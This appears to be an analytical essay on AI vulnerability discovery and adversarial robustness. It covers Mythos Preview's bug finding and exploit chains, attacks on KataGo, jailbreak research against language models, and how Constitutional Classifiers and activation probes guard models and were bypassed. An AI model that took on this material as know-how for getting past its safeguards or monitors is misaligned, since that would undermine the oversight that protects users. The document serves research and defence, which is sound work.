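To find the OpenBSD flaw, a model needs to know only one thing about attackers, which is that they can put any numbers they like in a message. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Augur*, write the general problem in a way that makes this clear. Let $I$ be the set of inputs an attacker can supply to a program $P$, let $\Pi_P(I)$ be everything the program can do when given them, and let $\text{ERR}$ be the set of executions that reach an error. The vulnerabilities are

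$$\Pi_P(I)\cap\text{ERR}$$

Only the set $I$ depends on the attacker. Someone has to decide what belongs in it, for example whether an attacker can edit a configuration file, but they can do this in advance and without considering anyone's motives. The rest of the problem is determining whether a certain condition can occur.

Other steps in Anthropic's loop require a little more thought about the attacker. Ranking the files requires considering the attack surface, and judging whether a flaw is interesting means asking what somebody could gain from it. Writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, requires planning. Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen exploits for the Linux kernel that each combined two to four vulnerabilities, because no single one gave enough control. The target program stays the same during this planning, which seems to make the task considerably easier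 than winning over a maintainer, as Jia Tan did with xz.

Defenders can benefit from this ability too. When Carlini and colleagues read the code around a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, they might have expected a standard protection to make the flaw harmless. The model's working exploit showed that the protection didn't cover that code. This supports a weak form of the argument's third premise: a reviewer who can't devise an attack may recognise a flaw but underestimate it.

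### What a crash proves

Many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found involve memory. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a running program if it reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. When a model reports such a flaw, anyone can check it by running the program with AddressSanitizer on the model's input. Carlini and colleagues say that this check perfectly separates real memory flaws from imagined ones. They had earlier sent Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were real.

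Because the check is this reliable, the search can succeed even if most runs fail. If only one run in a thousand finds a particular flaw, three thousand independent runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Without an automatic check, a person might have to read thousands of reports to identify the successful run. Anthropic ran its loop on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the TCP flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

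A crash proves a flaw exists, but a program that doesn't crash may still have one. In the usual loop, the model runs the program to test code it suspects, so code it wrongly judges safe goes untested. Luo and colleagues add that a second model may overlook the same cases as the first, which also limits Anthropic's final step.

Code-Augur tries to test a model's reasons for judging code safe. The model writes the assumption behind its verdict into the program as an assertion, a line that raises an alarm if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then looks for an input that triggers the alarm. In one example, a colour-management library stores the number of channels in an image, such as red, green and blue, in two places. A function compares the colour formats, so a model could easily conclude that the two numbers always match. But the function accepts a wildcard format without comparing anything,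 so one number can be 13 while the other is 1. The program doesn't crash until much later, in a different file. An assertion that the numbers are equal fails immediately, which gives the fuzzer a much easier target.

In Code-Augur, a language model supplies a specification based on its understanding of the program, and a fuzzer, which has no such understanding, searches for inputs that violate it. Using widely available models, Code-Augur found 34% to 370% more flaws on two benchmarks than the systems Luo and colleagues compared it with. It also found 22 new flaws in open-source projects, 16 of which developers have fixed or confirmed.

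### Recognising a flaw in an excerpt

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill at both to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is good evidence that general ability can produce the skill, but not that the skill requires it. Similarly, a language model got better at mathematics by playing Kuhn Poker, but this doesn't mean that poker requires mathematics at that level.

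In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort argues that much smaller models can do a large part of the work of finding vulnerabilities. His company, AISLE, runs an AI system for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in that claim. Fort gave eight models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw. The function copies data from the network into a buffer that is too small for it. All eight models recognised the problem, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One small model worked out the whole chain and another got part of it, but a third described the code as "robust to such scenarios".

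After a reader asked, Fort also tested whether models could tell that the fixed FreeBSD function was safe. He ran six models three times on each version. The table shows how many of their verdicts were right and how they did on the OpenBSD flaw.

| Model | FreeBSD, flawed | FreeBSD, patched | OpenBSD chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Complete |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Missed |
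| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Missed |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Partial |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Missed |

A program that always answered "vulnerable" would get the same FreeBSD results as the last three models. The perfect scores on the flawed version therefore prove very little for most of the models, although several correctly calculated how much space was left. Only GPT-OSS-120b's result is hard to dismiss. But it failed a simple test on a harmless piece of Java that a smaller model passed, so Fort describes this ability as "jagged".

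The models also had help that Mythos Preview did not. Fort chose the function for them and told them that its data came from the network. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not require the models to search a whole codebase.

He has separate evidence about whole codebases. In a reply under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he says that AISLE's full system found six confirmed vulnerabilities in curl, a program for transferring data, after Mythos Preview had scanned it. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he counts three published FreeBSD flaws for each company in one release cycle. These results suggest that defenders don't need one particular model, but they don't show that a small model could do the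 whole job, because AISLE's system has used many models, including Anthropic's, and the software around them has a lot of security expertise built into it.

### Specialists and assembled systems

*VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) may offer the best case for using a narrow model to find vulnerabilities. It describes a model of the same name, with seven billion parameters, trained specifically for this task. Two larger reasoning models analysed thousands of pieces of code, and the small model learned from the analyses that reached the right answer. When the larger models kept failing on a type of flaw, people wrote guidance on it and had the models try again. The finished small model beat both larger models, as well as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on functions it had not seen. It also did well on types of flaw that were missing from its training data, and on Java, a language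 it had not been trained on.

Adding general mathematics and coding problems to VulnLLM-R's training did not help. Nie and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned what it could from similar data, because they built it from a general-purpose language model. Its knowledge of vulnerabilities came from larger general models and from people. This fits Drexler's picture, in which broad systems help develop a narrower one that then does the job.

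To search whole projects, the researchers gave VulnLLM-R a tool for looking up other functions and a program that showed it some of the paths by which data could reach the code it was checking. With these, it found 15 new vulnerabilities in five popular projects. In a separate test on known flaws, the older general models found at least as many as VulnLLM-R but raised far more false alarms. In FreeRDP, a program for controlling computers remotely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions. VulnLLM-R did worse than the general models on the web server Nginx, where some flaws depended on functions far apart in the code. The general models may have done better because they had learned how Nginx works during training.

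DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested a different way to make up for a model's weaknesses, by combining it with older tools. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on well-known open-source projects in which the organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted vulnerabilities.

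*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined how the systems worked. To prove a vulnerability, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. Most teams looked for such inputs in two ways. In one, a language model wrote small programs to generate good starting inputs for a fuzzer, which then searched for inputs that worked. In the other, a language model and program-analysis tools picked out suspicious code, and a model tried to build an input that would trigger the flaw. The two methods helped each other, since even a model's failed attempts gave the fuzzer new inputs to vary.

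The two teams that relied on fuzzing alone to find flaws finished last, so language models probably helped significantly, though the scores also depended heavily on patching. The second-placed team, Trail of Bits, chose not to use the most powerful reasoning models. It broke the work into well-defined tasks and used a language model only where older tools fell short. At least under these rules, careful human design could replace some of the model's breadth.

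### Epoch AI's review and the curl result

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and distinguished finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. On a combination of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The review calls this a clear advance.

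Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies gained access to the model. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. Epoch AI thought the practical gains were more likely to come from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity.

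Anthropic's own tests are some evidence that models also got better at finding vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused the mildest grade of crash 150 to 175 times and the next grade about 100 times. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of these two grades, more than twice as many as either. But it may have used more computation on each attempt, so these results don't show how the models would compare with equal computation.

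By contrast, in daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes a scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code with Mythos Preview that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Stenberg calls three false positives and the fourth "just a bug". Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools.

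Epoch AI inferred that the earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found. That may be right about this scan, but curl still had more vulnerabilities. By about the end of May, its maintainers had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for the next release and were receiving more than one new report a day, many from researchers using AI. A single scan is a poor measure of what a model can find if success varies as much between runs as it did on OpenBSD.

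Stenberg also notes that AI tools have so far found new instances of known kinds of error in curl, but no new kinds. He attributes their advantage over older analysers to their knowledge. This knowledge is about software rather than attackers, and it lets them notice that a comment describes something the code doesn't do, or that curl misuses another library or departs from a protocol's published rules.

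### Flaws that don't crash

A duplicated `goto fail;` line in Apple's code made it accept unverified servers without crashing. Carlini and colleagues call errors like this logic bugs, meaning that the code violates its specification or security model. Fuzzers are bad at finding them because they cause no obvious event to detect, and no equivalent of AddressSanitizer exists to confirm a model's report of one.

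Mythos Preview found logic bugs in web applications that let outsiders make themselves administrators, or log in without a password or a second authentication code. It also found a critical flaw in a cryptography library that let an attacker bypass certificate checks, which is close to what Apple's extra line did. Carlini and colleagues say that the model can reliably distinguish what code is meant to do from what it does, and understands, for instance, that a login function should admit only authorised users. But they give no total or false alarm rate for these logic bugs, and they acknowledge that they can't validate them nearly as well as memory flaws.

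The curl scan is a small test of this weakness. It found no memory flaws, so AddressSanitizer could not have confirmed any of its five claims, and the model checked them by rereading the source. The three false positives were limitations that curl's documentation already described. The model correctly identified what the code did but was wrong about what curl's developers had promised users. Only one of the five claims was correct, compared with all 112 in Firefox, although five claims from one program are too few to give a reliable rate.

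A program can sometimes detect a logic bug if designers first write a rule that the bug would break. Several flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge let an attacker run commands or reach files outside a permitted folder, and a program can watch for either event once a rule forbids it. Code-Augur's assertions do something similar for a single project, and both approaches depend on having the right rule.

A model can also infer a rule from the rest of the code. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes a system called MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised AI agents propose flaws, argue for and against them, and remove duplicates. One flaw it found in Windows spanned six files, and the best evidence for it was that another part of the same program handled the same situation correctly. Of the 16 Windows vulnerabilities that Microsoft credits to the system in May 2026, two let an attacker bypass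 a security feature, and nearly all the others involved memory errors. MDASH tries to prove each flaw by running the program, but only when the type of bug allows it. For one part of Windows, people had to add software that could build a valid log file before the system could prove its findings.

### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

People have to check the flaws that no program can confirm, and the number of reports can overwhelm them. A maintainer of the image-editing program ImageMagick needed between 30 minutes and an hour just to read and understand a typical security report. At half an hour each, two thousand reports would take a thousand hours to read.

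GitHub and Microsoft tried to do this work for maintainers in a pilot of MDASH on six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports. According to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, a Microsoft model scanned the code and GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix, spending about two days on each project. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates of real flaws, so the reduction doesn't measure the false alarm rate.

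By 15 November, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them, which depended on how much time the maintainers had.

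## Whether robustness requires larger and more general models

The best vulnerability finders of 2026 are large, general-purpose language models. A reviewer may also need to be large and general to be robust, meaning that it performs well in the worst case. The claim that robustness takes more capacity, meaning more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), data or computation, is separate from the claim that it takes broader knowledge or reasoning. For example, a network with a billion parameters that can only recognise handwritten digits has plenty of capacity but almost no breadth. The argument for general cognition depends on the claim about breadth, but the mathematical results are about capacity.

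### Training against the worst nearby input

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand the most harmful inputs within an attacker's reach. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a minimum over models of a maximum over inputs:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

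Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $S$ for the set of changes the attacker may make, such as slightly altering each pixel's brightness. The procedure searches for the worst change to each training image by taking many small steps that increase the loss. It must repeat this search at every training step because the most harmful change depends on the current parameters.

An ordinary network recognised 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack. With adversarial training, it got 98.8% of unaltered digits right and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the tests. The method did less well on small colour photographs, with 87.3% right when unaltered and 45.8% under the strongest attack.

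Mądry and colleagues then varied the size of the network. The smallest one could learn to recognise ordinary digits, but when they trained it against a strong attack, it gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks did learn, and the larger the network, the lower its loss under attack. This is probably because resisting an attack requires a more complicated boundary between classes, which takes more parameters. A straight line may easily separate two groups of points, but if an attacker can move each point anywhere within a small box, the boundary has to separate the boxes and may have to bend a great deal to do so.

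The extra capacity gave the network no knowledge beyond digits. The designers supplied all the necessary information about the attacker when they chose $S$ and the search method. The choice of search method mattered because networks trained against a weak, one-step attack could still have no resistance to a stronger one.

### A theorem about size

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved that robustness requires a large model in one setting. Suppose a model has to fit $n$ examples, each consisting of $d$ numbers and a label. Fitting them takes about $n$ parameters, just as solving $n$ equations usually takes $n$ unknowns. But the fitted function $f$ may be very jagged, so that a tiny change to the input changes the output a lot. The Lipschitz constant, $\text{Lip}(f)$, measures this as the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in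 the input that caused it.

Let $p$ be the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the noise in the labels, the part that the inputs don't determine. With high probability, every function $f$ that the model can represent satisfies

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\sigma^2-\eta\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}\right)$$

where $\eta$ is any positive margin and $\tilde\Omega$ hides constants and logarithms. In words, if a model fits the examples so closely that it has fitted some of the noise, its function must be steep unless $p$ is around $nd$ or more.

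For example, a dataset might have 10,000 inputs of 100 numbers each. About 10,000 parameters are enough to fit it, but the square root is then 10. It falls to 5 with 40,000 parameters and to 1 with a million.

The theorem has three assumptions. The labels must contain noise. The model's output must change smoothly with its parameters, whose values can't be enormous. The inputs must satisfy a condition called isoperimetry, or be a mixture of groups that do. Under isoperimetry, any function with a small Lipschitz constant gives nearly the same output for nearly all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to other inputs.

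The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data, and labels that are +1 or −1 at random. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, isoperimetry makes it nearly constant, so it matches all $n$ labels with a probability of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

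$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

This is practically zero unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

The theorem is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to exact numbers. In a version with explicit constants, *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) multiplies a similar square root by only $\eta/512$. Bubeck and Sellke applied the theorem to real data in what they call a "highly speculative" comparison. The digit collection has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, but the pixels depend on one another, so Bubeck and Sellke guessed that its effective dimension was between 15 and 150. This gives roughly 1 to 10 million parameters, while Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust at somewhere between 200,000 and 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least ten times more than the robustly trained networks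 of the time had.

The theorem doesn't imply anything about reasoning. Bubeck and Sellke show that $n(d+1)$ parameters are enough, using a function that stores every example. Its output for a new input is similar to the answer for a nearby stored example and fades to zero with distance. This smooth lookup table is about as small as the theorem allows, but it can't reason, and it would be useless for reviewing a pull request unlike any it had stored. The size requirement also doesn't apply if a model's designers stop training before it fits the noise. Design constraints can provide robustness too, as in a monotonic malware detector, which resists added features.

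### Superhuman at Go, but beatable by amateurs

Go is a good test of whether great skill brings robustness, because an attacker can make only legal moves and the rules determine the winner. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly through self-play and is far better than any human. Before each move, it simulates many possible continuations.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Training it took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent won 96% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo that simulated 4,096 moves per turn, and 72% against one that simulated ten million.

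The opponent loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo rates large ring-shaped groups of stones as almost impossible to capture until it is too late to save them. One of the researchers, the amateur player Kellin Pelrine, learned to exploit this weakness and beat KataGo without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the original paper on the attack, reports convincing human wins over a range of other superhuman programs.

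Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring-shaped positions to its training. The researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a program around a vision transformer, because the usual type of network mostly combines information from neighbouring points and might have trouble with large shapes. The table shows how each program performed against an attacker trained to beat it, when the program simulated 65,536 moves per turn.

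| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Ring-shaped positions in training | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks they had trained on. After the nine rounds, for instance, KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo simulated 512 moves per turn. When KataGo simulated 4,096 moves, the same attacker won only 4%, so the training had made attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

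Knowledge outside Go would not obviously have helped KataGo. It seems to lack the ability to learn a general idea from examples. Its training included many rings, yet it kept failing on variations that people handle just as easily. Novices can learn the defence from a short explanation, perhaps because they already know about loops and enclosures from elsewhere. If so, this would slightly favour broader knowledge.

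The lesson that skill and robustness differ has lasted. *The Hawk Effect*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposes rating AI systems on two scales, one for competence at ordinary tasks and one for how much work an adaptive attacker must do to make them fail. It describes such failures as a structural risk for any deployed system with finite capacity, but supports this claim with argument rather than experiment.

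### Does size help language models?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters on simple classification tasks, then attacked them automatically. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Even the smallest model classified about 98% of unaltered messages correctly, so a model of any of these sizes can filter ordinary spam well without being robust.

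Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation because each example took more to process. They also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly, but models of every size lost most of their resistance when it changed more.

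Howe and colleagues also compared the costs to each side. For a model of fixed size, the computation an attacker needs to keep the same success rate grows roughly as

$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute on adversarial training would only double the compute an attacker needs. Larger models start from a better position, and Howe and colleagues think that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this is a long extrapolation from small models and simple tasks.

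### Does longer reasoning help?

Language models can also use more computation by reasoning for longer before they answer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions. This is better evidence for the claim about reasoning than the studies of size provide, because the models stayed the same.

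The benefit of extra reasoning seems to depend on what a model has already learned. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helped most when a model was already fairly robust, and that model size did not explain the pattern. It proposes that a model can reason its way to following a security rule only if it can make sense of the attacked input, which is easier if it was trained on something similar. KataGo's record is consistent with this. It did better when it simulated ten million moves per turn instead of 4,096, but it still lost most of its games, perhaps because it kept misjudging the rings in its simulations.

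Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning makes smaller open models more robust too. But if outsiders can access the intermediate reasoning, it adds to the attack surface, and longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

### When the target is smarter than the attacker

The third premise of the argument for general cognition implies that a defender should be at least as capable as its attacker. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested something close to this by having language models try to jailbreak other language models, or get them to give harmful help that their developers meant to prevent. Across more than 600 pairs, more capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable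 than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on social science questions also tended to succeed more often, so skill at understanding people may matter.

This is some of the best evidence for the argument, but it covers only attacks that imitate human testers, who rely partly on persuasion. KataGo was much better at Go than its attacker and still lost. More capable language models have probably also had more safety training, which could explain part of the drop.

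Safety work seems to matter more for robustness than general ability does. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at AISI, presents data from a public competition in which a model's score on a science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI's testers had jailbroken every model they tried, but jailbreaking one took about ten minutes, while jailbreaking another, released six months later, took over seven hours. Davies attributes such gains mainly to targeted effort by developers. Robustness can also vary widely within one model. In one case, the testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse, which the model's developer had worked hard to prevent, and about ten minutes to get help with other kinds of harm.

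*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a July 2026 comparison by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, supports the same conclusion. It estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. An attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every area tested cost $58, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be broken for under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. All four were leading models, so differences in general ability are unlikely to explain a more than hundredfold gap in cost. FAR.AI says every weakness it found already has a known defence.

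Neither of the two strongest models is invulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It also says that an alleged narrower jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. According to CybersecAsia, Anthropic restored access with an updated safety classifier, which it claims blocks that exploit in over 99% of cases. This fix changed a safeguard around the model and did not require a more capable model.

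### How small can a guard be?

Anthropic has tested whether a small model can guard a large one, which would show that a robust reviewer need not be as capable as what it reviews. Its Constitutional Classifiers monitor conversations with its models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train them, designers first write rules about what is allowed and what isn't. Language models then generate examples of both, including disguised ones, and the classifiers learn from these (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

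In the first prototype, the guard and the model it protected were both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An estimated 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for practical use.

The next version used a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an automated test, the guarded system blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Sonnet alone. The guard increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In a later public challenge, according to Anthropic, participants found one universal jailbreak. Still, when Sharma and colleagues trained guards of five sizes on the same data, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false alarm rate.

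*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that needs far less computation than the older design. The table compares four designs, with the older design's computation set at 100. The third column gives the number of serious weaknesses testers found per 1,000 attempts.

| Design | Cost | Serious weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
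| One guard that reads both together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a guard if needed | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Reading each answer together with its question helps the guard because an answer can look harmless on its own. This roughly halved the rate of serious weaknesses, although the design also used a larger model to check answers.

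The last design starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the guarded model's own internal activity. As the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), the probe calculates

$$P(\text{harmful})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

where $a$ is a list of numbers from inside the model, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. For a typical open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate guard with four billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two scores together decide whether to block the exchange. Anthropic puts the added computing cost at about 1% for one of its larger models.

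The probe can be tiny only because the guarded model has already interpreted the text. On a set of about 7,000 past jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as the separate Haiku guard, and the two together did much better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. But a probe needs access to the internals of the model that produces the text, so it can't check a stranger's pull request in the same way, although a developer could attach one to the model that reads the request.

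The improvement in robustness is also less certain than the savings. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the oldest design and one in 198,000 attempts on the newest. If the attempts were independent, the single success on the newest design would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, which is higher than the rate observed for the oldest. In the bounty programme, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found some for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced what it believes is the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

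These guards have a much narrower job than the models they protect. Each one only has to judge how likely an exchange is to be harmful. The designers supplied the rules and examples of known attack techniques in advance, and the guard doesn't have to make any plans. But all the separate guards began as general language models and were then trained further, so the tests can't show how well a guard would do without that broad background.

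## Allocating defences with security games

Reviewers can't study every change to a large codebase in depth, so they must choose which ones to examine closely. If they always examine the login code and skim the rest, an attacker who notices will put a backdoor somewhere else. A security game is a mathematical model for spreading a limited number of checks over many targets when an attacker may be watching.

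### One audit and two modules

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a plan, and a follower sees it and responds. In a security game, the leader is a defender with too few guards, patrols or audits to cover every target. The plan sets the probability that each target is protected, and the attacker learns these probabilities before choosing a target.

Suppose a project has two modules and time for one deep audit per release. An attack on module A costs the project 10 if nobody audits A, and an attack on module B costs 4 if nobody audits B. An audit prevents the whole loss, and the attacker gains whatever the project loses. If the defender audits A with probability $p$ and B otherwise, the expected losses are

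$$L_A=10(1-p),\qquad L_B=4p$$

| Chance of auditing A | Loss if the attacker picks A | Loss if the attacker picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 5/7 | 20/7 | 20/7 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2 |

The two losses are equal when $10(1-p)=4p$, which gives $p=5/7$ and a loss of 20/7, or about 2.9. Auditing A more often would increase the loss from an attack on B, and auditing A less often would increase the loss from an attack on A, so no other plan has a smaller worst case.

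The defender doesn't have to guess which module the attacker prefers, because the expected loss is the same whether the attacker always targets A, always targets B or tosses a coin. The spam filter designed as a game was less robust, because it could fail against a sender unlike the one its designers had imagined. The defender's strategy here is a clear counterexample to the second premise of the argument for general cognition, that a good reviewer must anticipate whatever the attacker might do. But the guarantee covers only the average over the defender's random choices, and the loss in any one release may still be 10.

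The defender needs a complete list of targets, correct payoffs and reliable audits. If an attack on B really causes a loss of 8, the same plan allows an expected loss of 40/7, or about 5.7. The calculation also assumes a single attack. If someone attacks both modules at once, the defender should always audit A and accept the loss of 4.

The plan can be public, but each release's random choice has to stay secret until the attacker has acted. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), which applies these games to network monitoring, proves that randomising is no better than the best fixed plan if the attacker sees the choice first. In the example, randomising is worse, because the attacker would hit B whenever the defender audited A, and A otherwise. The average loss would be 5.7, compared with 4 under the best fixed plan.

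Attackers who watch for long enough can learn the probabilities in a defender's random plan. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives this as the usual reason for assuming that a defender can commit to such a plan, since repetition builds a reputation for following it. The same plan may also work against an attacker who doesn't watch. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in many games with a single attack, the defender's plan is also an equilibrium plan when the attacker can't observe it.

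### Predicting attackers who make mistakes

Knowing more about the attacker can help when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. Suppose the attacker would gain 5 from either module, while the project's losses stay at 10 for A and 4 for B. If the defender audits A slightly more than half the time, the attacker will prefer B, and the expected loss falls to about 2. But if the defender is wrong about the attacker, who attacks A instead, the expected loss is about 5. Opponent modelling therefore improves the expected result but makes the worst case worse.

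Real attackers also make mistakes. The quantal response model allows for this by making better options more likely without making them certain. If option $i$ has expected payoff $U_i$ for the attacker, the probability of choosing it is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. At $\lambda=0$ the attacker chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows the attacker almost always picks the best option. To fit it, researchers watch people choose and find the value that makes the observed choices $c_1,c_2,\dots$ most probable:

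$$\hat\lambda=\arg\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \sum_j \ln q_{c_j}(\lambda)$$

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, fitted $\lambda$ to the choices of 80 online workers who each played 35 rounds of a treasure game. Players saw eight gates, the reward and penalty at each, and the probability that one of three guards stood behind it. The best fit was $\lambda=0.55$, which means that when one option was worth two points more than another, people chose it about three times as often.

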